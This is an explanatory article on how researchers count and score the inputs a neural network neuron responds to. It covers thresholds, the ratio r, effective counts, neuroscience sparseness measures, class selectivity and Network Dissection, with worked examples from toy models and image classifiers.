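# Measuring polysemanticity by counting the inputs a neuron responds to

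## What does it mean for a neuron to respond to many inputs?

A neural network is an arithmetic function made of many units called neurons. Training adjusts the numbers inside it until it performs a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody decides in advance what any single neuron will do, so researchers have to find out by experiment. The simplest experiment is to present many inputs and see which ones activate the neuron. Often these inputs are of different kinds. For example, one neuron in a well-known image classifier responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features (properties of the input that the network represents) and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The obvious way to measure polysemanticity is to count. Counting is easy, but the result is rather hard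 to interpret, mainly because researchers must decide what "respond" means and what to count.

### Neurons, features and concepts

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, its bias. An activation function turns the sum into the neuron's output, which is its activation. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

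a = max(0, w · x + b)

A neuron's activation is a = max(0, w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has activation 2 for the input (2, 1) and activation 0 for the input (1, 2). *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes how each neuron in the first layer divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary. The neuron is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other. The weights set the tilt of the boundary, and the bias sets its position.

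A layer is a set of neurons whose activations together form the input to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer takes pixels as input, while later layers take only the activations of earlier neurons. For any one input, a layer's activations form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a network can represent something along such a direction without having a neuron dedicated to it.

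An input is what the network receives, such as one photograph or one stretch of text. Definitions of a feature vary. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input. In practice, this is a direction in a layer, and often a single neuron. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review*, add the condition that a feature must not break down into simpler independent factors. A concept is a property that people can name and label, such as "cat" or "wheel".

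Features and concepts often coincide, but they need not. Olah and colleagues found a family of neurons that respond to a finely varying pattern on one side of an image patch and a coarsely varying one on the other. These neurons seem to help locate the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. They initially confused the researchers, and a list of concepts written beforehand would probably not include "fine on the left, coarse on the right". But experimenters usually have only such a list, because nobody knows the full set of features in a trained network. The full set is available only in toy models, where the researcher builds the features into the data.

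### The cat and car neuron

The standard example of polysemanticity comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Olah and colleagues report that unit 55 in its layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting a property they share, perhaps sleekness. If so, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, according to AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety. The site reports that researchers who ran experiments of this kind found only cats and cars. This slightly oversimplifies the neuron's responses, since *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article on the same neuron, lists cats, foxes and cars. But a fox's face is so similar to a cat's that adding foxes does little to connect either animal with a car.

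Feature visualization, the method that the 2017 article is named after, gives better evidence. The experimenter starts from random noise and repeatedly alters the image to raise the neuron's activation, so everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation. A single run tends to produce only one kind of picture, so the experimenter makes several at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For this neuron, Olah and colleagues describe the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtler property shared by all of them.

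Language models also contain such neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to request a web page.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. Such an explanation would identify what each neuron detects, then use the weights to work out how those detections combine. This works for some neurons, such as a car neuron that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, whose weights favour wheels at the bottom of its input window and car windows at the top. Bereska and Gavves point out that if every neuron were like this, understanding a network would be no harder than characterising all its neurons and their connections. But activity in a polysemantic neuron is ambiguous. When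 unit 55 is active, the photograph could contain a cat or a car. The weights are ambiguous too. Olah and colleagues describe two connected neurons with five meanings each, where a single weight represents 25 connections between meanings that nobody can consider separately. Adding a third such neuron to the chain gives 125 paths.

A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to one another. A space of n dimensions can fit only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, so the presence of one disturbs the reading of the others, but this is tolerable as long as few features occur at once. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears,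 car wheels and clock faces and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, the likely cause is a car wheel, which a later neuron can detect from the combination. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues found when they trained models in a way that ruled it out.

If features lie along directions rather than neurons, researchers can try to recover those directions by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. The SAE converts a layer's activations into a list of numbers, usually a longer one, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and also the total size of the entries, which keeps the number of nonzero entries small. Each entry is the activation of one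 latent, a unit of the SAE rather than of the network under study. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They call the latents "features", although the match between latents and features is a hypothesis.

### Selectivity in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were recording what single cells respond to long before anyone did the same with artificial neurons. According to Black and colleagues, the dominant view for about a century was the neuron doctrine, which held that the way to understand a brain is to work out the responses of its individual cells. Its famous successes include the discovery of cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's descriptions of cells in the visual cortex. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, trace to Hubel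 and Wiesel the notion of pure selectivity, in which a cell's activity follows a single variable. Such cells proved harder to find elsewhere in the cortex. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, reported that cells in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, credit this line of work with the term "mixed selectivity". Tye and colleagues now regard pure selectivity as the exception in the cortex. The Columbia statistician Liam Paninski argues in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that an experimenter who lowers a single electrode can overlook quieter cells with broad responses, so the older technique may have made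 pure selectivity look more common than it is. Black and colleagues treat mixed selectivity as neuroscience's name for polysemanticity, but the two terms are only roughly equivalent. Tye and colleagues also apply "mixed selectivity" to a cell that fires only when a certain cue and a certain context occur together, whereas the cat and car neuron responds to either a cat or a car alone.

### Counting the responses

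The counting procedure is much the same for a brain and for a neural network. The experimenter chooses a set of probe inputs, presents them one at a time and records the neuron's activation for each. The experimenter then uses a threshold to decide which activations qualify as responses, and counts them. This response count may be a number of probe inputs, features or concepts, depending on what the experimenter tallies.

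*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* reports recordings from 25 patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, deep in the side of the brain, so that doctors could monitor their seizures. The patients saw 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories, ten times each. The researchers recorded 4,917 units, each the signal of one cell or of a few that they could not tell apart. Under a fixed criterion for a response, 785 units, about 16%, responded to at least one picture by firing more.

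A count includes weak and strong responses equally, as long as they pass the threshold. Many researchers therefore prefer to measure selectivity, which is the degree to which a neuron's response is concentrated on one or a few inputs. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* gives both kinds of figure. Units in that region respond on average to 1–3% of the pictures presented, which is a count expressed as a percentage. One hippocampal unit produced 45% of all its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge, which indicates a concentration that a count would not capture.

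Every such result depends on the probe set, the threshold and what the experimenter treats as one item. For example, suppose a neuron has these activations for six photographs.

| Photograph | Activation |
|---|---|
| Face of a tabby cat | 5.0 |
| Face of a Siamese cat | 4.6 |
| Front of a car | 3.2 |
| Legs of a cat | 2.1 |
| Face of a fox | 1.4 |
| Teapot | 0.2 |

The neuron responds to six probe inputs at a threshold of 0, five at a threshold of 1, and three at a threshold of 3. If we count concepts instead of inputs at a threshold of 1, it responds to three (cat, fox, car) or two (animal, car), depending on how we group them. If we raise the threshold to 3 and leave the car out of the probe inputs, the neuron responds only to two cat faces and looks monosemantic.

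Tests can miss some of the inputs a neuron responds to, since no one can present every possible input. Vaccari and colleagues warn that some cells that seem selective may be mixed cells that nobody has tested enough. The same limit applies to artificial neurons. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, including tests on natural photographs and synthetic images, but conceded that some rare second kind of stimulus might also activate them.

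They also allowed that such a stimulus might activate the neurons only weakly, in which case finding it would depend on the threshold. A ReLU supplies a natural threshold at zero, but counting every input above zero treats a weak response to the teapot the same as a strong response to the tabby. Black and colleagues describe the usual way of finding polysemantic neurons as collecting the examples with the highest activations and noticing that they fall into distinct groups. This in effect sets the threshold very high, so a neuron with one strong meaning and three weaker ones may look monosemantic.

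The most awkward choice is what to treat as one item, because more data will not settle it. The 2017 and 2020 descriptions of unit 55 both have three entries, but one list separates foxes from cats and the other separates cat legs from cat faces. Merging the lists gives four entries. *Feature Visualization* also describes a neuron that responds to many types of ball, which is surely one meaning however many balls the probe set contains, and a neuron for dog fur that also responds to a spoon of similar colour and texture. Counting by object label would give the fur neuron two unrelated concepts, although a single texture accounts for both. ImageNet makes the problem worse because it distinguishes about a hundred kinds of dog. A neuron that detects dog heads in general could have a count near a hundred by label but only one by feature.

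A similar issue arises in neuroscience. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* notes that the complex cells of the visual cortex are a textbook case of pure selectivity, yet respond to a large fraction of natural stimuli. Vaccari and colleagues suspect that whether a cell counts as purely selective or mixed depends partly on how variables are named. A cell that tracks an object's position tends to be classed as selective, even though position has horizontal and vertical components, while a cell that tracks position and context is classed as mixed.

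## How are the responses counted when the features are known?

In a toy model, a small network trained on artificial data, the researcher chooses the features in advance and so avoids the awkward question of what to treat as one item. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that this makes it possible to study superposition in such models.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, built each training input from a list of 512 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. In their standard setting, a feature is absent from 63 inputs out of 64 and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1, so an input contains about eight features on average. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 numbers into 64, which forces the features' directions to overlap. The network receives these 64 numbers, and its main task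 is to recover the original 512. It has one hidden layer, usually of 1,024 ReLU neurons.

To find out what these neurons respond to, the experimenter switches on each feature in turn at strength 1, leaves the others at zero and records the activation of every neuron. The results form a table with one row per neuron and one column per feature, which for this network has 524,288 entries. No table from a brain or a photograph classifier can be this exact, because here the activations have no noise and the probe inputs cover every feature. The experimenter can also calculate each entry from the weights and biases. It equals max(0, v + b), where v is the total weight with which the feature reaches the neuron after the compression, and b is the neuron's bias.

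A row of the table shows every feature that one neuron responds to, and a column shows every neuron that responds to one feature. Neuroscientists have separate names for measures of rows and columns. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* defines lifetime sparseness as how unevenly one cell responds to different odours, and population sparseness as how unevenly different cells respond to one odour. Polysemanticity is a property of rows. A column can have several entries even if every row has only one, because several monosemantic neurons can respond to the same feature.

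### Counting above a threshold

The simplest summary of a row is the thresholded response count. At a threshold τ, this is the number of features j for which h(Fⱼ) > τ, where h(Fⱼ) is the neuron's activation when feature j is on alone at strength 1.

Suppose a toy model has five features and three neurons, with the responses below. The last two columns give measures that don't use a threshold.

| Neuron | Responses to the five features | Count above 0 | Count above 0.2 | Ratio r | Effective count |
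|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.88 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |

Neuron A is monosemantic by any standard, but the order of B and C depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0, B responds to five features and C to four, so B looks the most polysemantic. At 0.2, B has the same count as A. At 0.6, C's count falls to zero, even though C divides its activity evenly among four features.

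Neurons like B are fairly common. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to compute absolute values, many neurons had a large weight for one "primary" feature and smaller weights for one or more "secondary" ones. The primary feature causes nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations, but the weaker activations are much more mixed. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, where many neurons look easy to interpret until someone examines their weaker activations.

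*Learning from Emergence* (2023) defines a neuron as activated when its output exceeds a threshold above zero, on the grounds that a neuron's output generally fluctuates somewhat even for unrelated inputs. But it describes thresholds as an impractical way to quantify activation.

Another problem with a threshold above zero is that the scale of a ReLU neuron's activations is partly arbitrary. If we triple B's incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weights by three, the network still computes the same function. But B's weak responses rise from 0.1 to 0.3, so its count at a threshold of 0.2 rises from one to five. Setting the threshold at a fraction of each neuron's largest response solves this problem, although somebody still has to choose the fraction.

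### The ratio r

Jermyn and colleagues used a graded score instead. For each neuron, they divide the largest response by the sum of all the positive responses:

r = maxⱼ h(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, h(Fⱼ)))

A neuron that responds to only one feature has r = 1, and one that responds equally to k features has r = 1/k. For B, r is 1/1.4, or 0.71. For C, it is 0.5/2, or 0.25. By this measure, C is more polysemantic than B. Rescaling a neuron does not change r.

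The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero when a neuron never activates, and it is too small to affect any neuron with a noticeable response. A neuron that never activates gets r = 0, which is lower than the 1/512 of a neuron that responds equally to all 512 features. When ranking neurons by r, it therefore helps to check for dead ones at the bottom, which are not polysemantic because they respond to no features.

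Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, though they say the exact cut-off is arbitrary. It is strict, because a neuron passes only if its responses to all the other features add up to no more than about a thousandth of its largest response. With 511 other features, that is an average of about two millionths per feature. Few biological neurons would pass, but a ReLU produces exact zeros, and in a trained toy model with 1,024 neurons the researchers found a sharp spike of neurons at r = 1, which would pass under any cut-off. The choice matters for neurons slightly below the spike, such as the best neurons for four of the features in one network, which had r between 0.9 and 0.999.

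Elhage and colleagues had shaded the neurons in some of their plots by how polysemantic they looked, judging by eye. A formula allows thousands of neurons to be compared by the same standard. Jermyn and colleagues also checked the formula against the full table by sorting the rows by r. Many of the neurons near the top responded to only one feature, while those lower down could respond to a large fraction of the features.

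### The effective count

The ratio depends on the largest response and the total, so it ignores how the rest of the activity is distributed. A neuron with one response of 0.5 and another of 0.5 has the same r as a neuron with one response of 0.5 and five of 0.1. The effective count distinguishes them. It is the square of the summed responses divided by the sum of the squared responses:

effective count = (Σⱼ h(Fⱼ))² / Σⱼ h(Fⱼ)²

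If k responses all equal s and the rest are zero, the effective count is (ks)²/(ks²), which is k. For neuron C, it is 2²/1 = 4, the same as the ordinary count. For B, it is 1.4²/1.04, or about 1.88, because squaring makes the four weak responses contribute much less than the strong one. The two neurons just mentioned have effective counts of 2 and about 3.3.

If no response is negative, we can write each one as a share p of the neuron's total. Then 1/r is 1 divided by the largest share, and the effective count is 1 divided by Σp². Since Σp² is an average of the shares, weighted by the shares themselves, it cannot exceed the largest share. The effective count is therefore never below 1/r, and it is also never above the number of nonzero responses. For B, the three measures are 1.4, 1.88 and 5, and they differ only in how much the weak responses contribute.

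An effective count near 2 can come from two features of similar importance or from one strong response and several weak ones. A neuron with responses of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 has an effective count of exactly 2, only slightly higher than B's. To tell whether a neuron has a second meaning or only a background of weak ones, the experimenter has to look at the neuron's row of responses.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate how many features a whole layer represents. Each feature's direction in the layer is given by a vector of weights, and the vector's length measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The squared lengths go into the formula in place of a neuron's responses. Squaring first makes weak entries count for even less. For example, squaring neuron B's responses would lower its effective count from 1.88 to 1.08.

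### The link to sparseness in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have used a version of the effective count since the 1990s. In *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, Treves and Rolls (1991) studied how many patterns of activity a network can store and later retrieve from a partial cue. Earlier theories had mostly treated neurons as either on or off, in which case the sparseness of a pattern is the fraction of neurons that are on. Treves and Rolls needed a measure of sparseness that also worked for graded firing rates. They found that this measure, called a, was the crucial influence on how many patterns a network could retrieve.

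Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, applied the measure to single neurons. If a neuron fires at rate rᵢ for stimulus i out of n stimuli, then

a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)

The value a is the effective count divided by n. Rolls and Tovee describe it as the proportion of stimuli to which the neuron responds. In the example, a is 0.2 for neuron A, about 0.38 for B and 0.8 for C. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* uses the same formula for the hidden neurons of artificial networks.

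The effective count is easier than a to compare across models with different numbers of features. If we add five more features to the toy model and A responds to none of them, its effective count is still 1, but a falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Readers also have to check the scale's direction. A low value of a means a selective neuron, but many neuroscientists now report a rescaled version, as in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*. On this rescaled score, S, 1 means a response to only one condition and 0 means equal responses to all. The effective count is then n − S(n − 1).

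Rolls and Tovee's results show how much the count depends on whether a neuron's spontaneous firing is included in its response. They recorded neurons in the temporal cortex of two macaques that were looking at 68 images, 23 of them faces, and selected neurons that responded at least twice as strongly to the best face as to the best other image. The average value of a was 0.65, which corresponds to an effective count of about 44 images. When they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate, the average fell to 0.33, or about 22 images.

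In an artificial network, a positive bias creates the same problem. We have assumed so far that neuron B has equal small weights for four secondary features. Its responses would be identical if it had a weight of 0.9 for the first feature, no weights for the others and a bias of 0.1. At a threshold of 0, it would again appear to respond to five features, although four of them have no connection to it. A probe input with every feature off distinguishes the two cases. The neuron with the positive bias gives 0.1, and subtracting this from each response in the row leaves a count of one.

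Jermyn and colleagues found that their polysemantic neurons tended to have positive biases and that most of them responded to most features. Some of those responses may reflect the bias more than the features. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in their main models of neurons by leaving out the hidden layer's bias, and they defined a polysemantic neuron as one with more than one weight. If a neuron has no bias and receives the features directly, its response to a single feature is its weight for that feature, provided the weight is positive.

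### Features at other strengths

The table records each feature at strength 1, although strengths vary in training. Without a bias, this hardly matters, since halving a feature's strength halves the response and leaves both r and the effective count unchanged. With a bias, a weak feature may produce no response at all. In one of Jermyn and colleagues' networks, the monosemantic neurons they examined did not respond until their feature reached a strength of about 0.4. This threshold helps the network, because a weak signal is more likely to come from interference by other features than from the neuron's own feature. In a network trained on rarer features, where interference was less frequent, the threshold was about 0.3.

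The number of features a neuron responds to can change with the strength of the probe. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 and 0.5 for two features and a bias of −0.4. At strength 1, its responses are 0.6 and 0.1, so it responds to both features. At strength 0.7, the second response disappears and the neuron looks monosemantic. At strength 0.3, it responds to neither. Strength 1 is a sensible choice for a neuron with a negative bias because it is the top of the range, where secondary features are most likely to produce a response. But a count at that strength does not measure how often those features activate the neuron in practice.

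### Negative responses and the absolute-value task

Features can also reduce a neuron's activation. If a ReLU neuron has no bias and a weight of −1 for some feature, its activation is zero when only that feature is on, the same as for a feature with no connection to the neuron. The inhibition is visible only when another feature activates the neuron at the same time. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) shows in toy models that when features are in superposition, unrelated features can both excite and inhibit the computation of a given output.

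Some activation functions allow negative activations, and a brain cell can fire below its spontaneous rate. The unmodified effective count doesn't work for negative responses. For responses of 1, −0.5, 0, 0 and 0, it gives 0.2, which makes no sense as a number of features. One solution is to replace negative responses with zero, which gives a count of 1. Jermyn and colleagues do this in the denominator of r, and *Distinct inhibitory neurons differently shape neuronal codes for sound intensity* does it for recordings from the auditory cortex, leaving out any neuron with no positive response. Another solution is to ignore the signs, which gives 1.8. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* does this for the visual cortex.

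Which solution is better depends on whether the decreases carry information. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* argues that some cells have both a preferred feature that raises their activity and an "anti-preferred" one that lowers it. Setting negative responses to zero would remove half of what such a cell encodes. Rolls and Tovee also saw a problem with this, and suggested measuring responses from the lowest firing rate to any stimulus instead.

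Jermyn and colleagues also used a task in which the features themselves could be negative and the network had to output their absolute values. The standard way to do this with ReLUs uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron responds when the feature is positive and the other when it is negative. Elhage and colleagues trained a six-neuron network on three such features, and it learned essentially this solution. But the original formula for r uses only positive probes, so every neuron that responds to negative values would have a row of zeros and look dead.

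For this task, Jermyn and colleagues therefore probed each feature at both +1 and −1 and replaced h(Fⱼ) throughout the formula with

h(Fⱼ) + h(−Fⱼ)

A neuron that responds only to negative values of one feature now correctly has r = 1. The change also reveals neurons that respond to positive values of one feature and negative values of another. If the two responses are equally strong, r falls from 1 to 0.5.

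Even the corrected measure can understate how much a weak response matters. Elhage and colleagues found neurons in their absolute-value models that stored two features at very different strengths. In their example, the input weights are 2 and −½, and the output weights are ½ and 2. The neuron responds with 2 to the first feature at +1 and with 0.5 to the second at −1, so r is 0.8 and the effective count is about 1.5. But the output weights exactly cancel this difference, so the neuron has two features that affect the output equally.

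### Responses that need two features

A neuron may also respond only when two features occur together. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use the simplest example:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If each feature is either 0 or 1, this neuron computes a logical AND. Its activation is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, so the neuron doesn't respond when features are probed one at a time. Its response count is zero and it has two nonzero weights, yet Hänni and colleagues call it monosemantic because it represents one thing, the combination of the two features.

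A whole layer can work like this. Hänni and colleagues designed a network that computes the AND of every possible pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron has a weight of 1 for a random subset of the features and a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether a pair is present, one averages the activations of the neurons whose subsets contain both features. A neuron with ten features in its subset responds to 45 pairs, but the single-feature table for the entire layer would contain only zeros.

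Testing combinations of features directly soon becomes impractical, because 512 features form 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) partly attributes how much networks can express to the fact that the possible patterns of active features far outnumber the features themselves. In Jermyn and colleagues' standard training inputs, eight of the 512 features are active on average, and there are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose eight. About one in 390 of these inputs would have exactly one active feature, the only kind of input in the table.

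For a single layer, the experimenter can take a shortcut by recording the sum that goes into the ReLU as well as the activation that comes out. In the AND neuron, this sum is −1 with no features on and 0 with either feature on alone, so each feature visibly raises it by 1. From the bias and each feature's effect on the sum, the experimenter can calculate the neuron's response to any combination. This works only because the features contribute independently to the sum. In a deeper network, earlier neurons may have combined the features, in which case the effects of single features no longer determine the response to a pair.

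## How is selectivity measured with labelled inputs in a trained network?

Researchers don't have a list of the features in a network trained on real photographs or text, so they use labels instead. A label is a word or category that a person has attached to an input, such as "Siamese cat" for a photograph. As in the toy model, the table of responses has one row per neuron, but each column stands for a label, and each entry summarises the neuron's responses to many inputs with that label. This creates two problems that toy models don't have. A label may not match any feature of the network, and inputs with the same label may produce very different responses.

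### The class selectivity index

Image classifiers come with ready-made labels, because people have already sorted their training photographs into classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used these classes to adapt a type of index that is common in neuroscience. For each neuron, they calculated the average activation for every class. They then compared the highest of these averages, μ_max, with the average across all the other classes, μ_rest:

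selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The class selectivity index is 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class and 0 for a neuron with the same average activation for every class. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, so each set of weights produces a grid of activations instead of one number. Morcos and colleagues average over the grid and treat the result as a single neuron's activation before computing the index.

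*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds a small constant to the denominator, as in the formula for r. A neuron that never activates therefore scores 0, the same as a neuron that responds equally to everything.

Suppose there are ten classes, and a neuron has an average activation of 1 for two of them and 0 for the other eight. Then μ_max is 1 and μ_rest is 1/9, so the index is (8/9)/(10/9), or 0.8. If the neuron responds equally to five classes, μ_rest is 4/9 and the index is 5/13, or about 0.38. In general, a neuron that responds equally to k of C classes scores (C − k)/(C + k − 2).

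The score therefore depends heavily on the number of classes, as the following table shows for ten classes and for the thousand in ImageNet.

| Classes with an equal response | Index with 10 classes | Index with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 50 | – | 0.91 |
| 500 | – | 0.33 |

A score of 0.8 corresponds to a neuron that responds to two classes out of ten, or to about 112 out of a thousand. With a thousand classes, a neuron that responds to fifty of them still looks highly selective. This makes the index a poor guide to polysemanticity in classifiers with many classes, unless the score is converted into a number of classes.

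For a fixed number of classes, the index ranks neurons in the same order as the ratio r applied to the class averages, since both depend only on the largest average and the total. Like r, the index therefore does not depend on how the remaining activity is distributed among the other classes.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of a neuron's information, because a neuron with a little information about every class would score low. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. They found that batch normalization, a training technique, lowered neurons' class selectivity but raised their mutual information in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

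Papers also use the name "class selectivity index" for different measures. In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), it is a score based only on the images that activate a neuron most. Each image adds to its class's total in proportion to how strongly it activates the neuron. The score is high if one class dominates and 0 if every image comes from a different class. A neuron that responds strongly to one class and weakly to several others could score near 1 on this index and much lower on Morcos and colleagues' index.

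### Labels and meanings

Suppose the ten classes are cats, dogs, horses, cows, sheep, teapots, violins, bridges, canoes and umbrellas. One neuron responds equally to the five kinds of animal. Another responds equally to sheep, teapots, violins, bridges and canoes. Both score 0.38, but the first neuron may detect fur, which is one feature, while the second probably has several unrelated meanings. The formula doesn't account for how the classes are related, so it cannot distinguish the two neurons.

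*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls a neuron "faceted" if it responds to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if the things are unrelated, such as dice and poetry. The paper concedes that this distinction is subjective for now, because shared meaning has no formal definition. Grouping the labels into broader categories helps in easy cases like the five animals, but the choice of categories is also subjective.

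Class labels can also make a polysemantic neuron look selective, because each label describes a whole photograph that may contain many things. A neuron that responded to both butterfly wings and the flowers that butterflies sit on would look selective for a single class if no other class contained many flowers. Separating the two meanings requires labels for parts of the image.

### Network Dissection

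*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a collection of such labels called Broden, which combines several existing datasets and covers objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but textures and scenes are labelled only for whole images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

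The method compares the area of an image where a neuron is active with the area where people have marked a concept. It has four steps:

1. Record the neuron's grid of activations for every image in Broden.
2. Find the activation that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images, and use this as its threshold.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the region where the neuron is above the threshold.
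4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the neuron's region and the concept's region by the number in at least one of them, adding up over all relevant images.

The result of the last step is called intersection over union, or IoU. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, which is a low bar. For example, if the neuron's region and the concept's region each cover 100 pixels and share 8, the IoU is 8/192, or about 0.042, so the neuron counts as a detector.

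However, the threshold in the second step makes high scores difficult for common concepts, because it limits a neuron's region to 0.5% of positions. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label. If a colour covered 15% of all pixels, a neuron that responded only to that colour could reach an IoU of at most about 0.5/15, or 0.033, and would fail the test.

Bau and colleagues also found that single neurons match human concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, and replaced them with 256 random combinations of those neurons by rotating the space of activations. The rotated layer contained the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts.

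For the same layer, raters considered 71% of the method's labels to be good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by people. This comparison covers only the 194 neurons that people could interpret consistently. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the neurons in that layer well. In one example, a person described a neuron as responding to horizontal lines, while the method labelled it "crosswalk".

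A bigger limitation for measuring polysemanticity is that Bau and colleagues keep only the best-matching concept for each neuron, even if several pass the threshold. They then count the distinct concepts a layer detects. This makes sense for comparing layers, but the cat and car neuron from InceptionV1 would get at most one label. Keeping every concept above 0.04 would give a response count for each neuron, but a neuron that responds only to the legs of cats might then be counted as responding to two concepts, "cat" and "leg".

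*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method because its matches are weak. The best examples that Bau and colleagues show have an IoU of only about 0.3. Even in ResNet, the network with the most interpretable neurons by this measure, only a small fraction of neurons pass 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any neuron. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports using the count to compare networks, but not treating any particular neuron as a lamp detector.

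### Measures that disagree

One way to check these methods is to apply several of them to the same neurons. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, did this for 5,210 neurons in AlexNet. They recorded each neuron's responses to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly.

One neuron, number 1199 in the layer fc6, appears to respond to Monarch butterflies. Its scores are as follows.

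| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating photographs that come from one class | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | Average for the best class compared with the average for the rest | 0.92 |
| Hit rate | Share of all Monarch photographs that are among those 60 | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | Share of Monarchs above a threshold minus share of other photographs above it, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
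| False alarms | Share of the photographs above that best threshold that are not Monarchs | About 0.99 |

An earlier study called a neuron an object detector if its precision was above 0.75, and this neuron easily qualifies. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the set do not activate the neuron at all, and the others produce activations across the whole range.

Two of the bad scores are less bad than they look. Sixty photographs can include at most 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs, so a hit rate of 0.05 is about as high as it could be at that threshold. The share of false alarms is high partly because other photographs outnumber Monarchs by about 580 to one. An informedness of 0.82 implies that at most 18% of the other photographs pass the threshold, but even 1% of those 720,000 photographs would be 7,200, far more than the total number of Monarchs.

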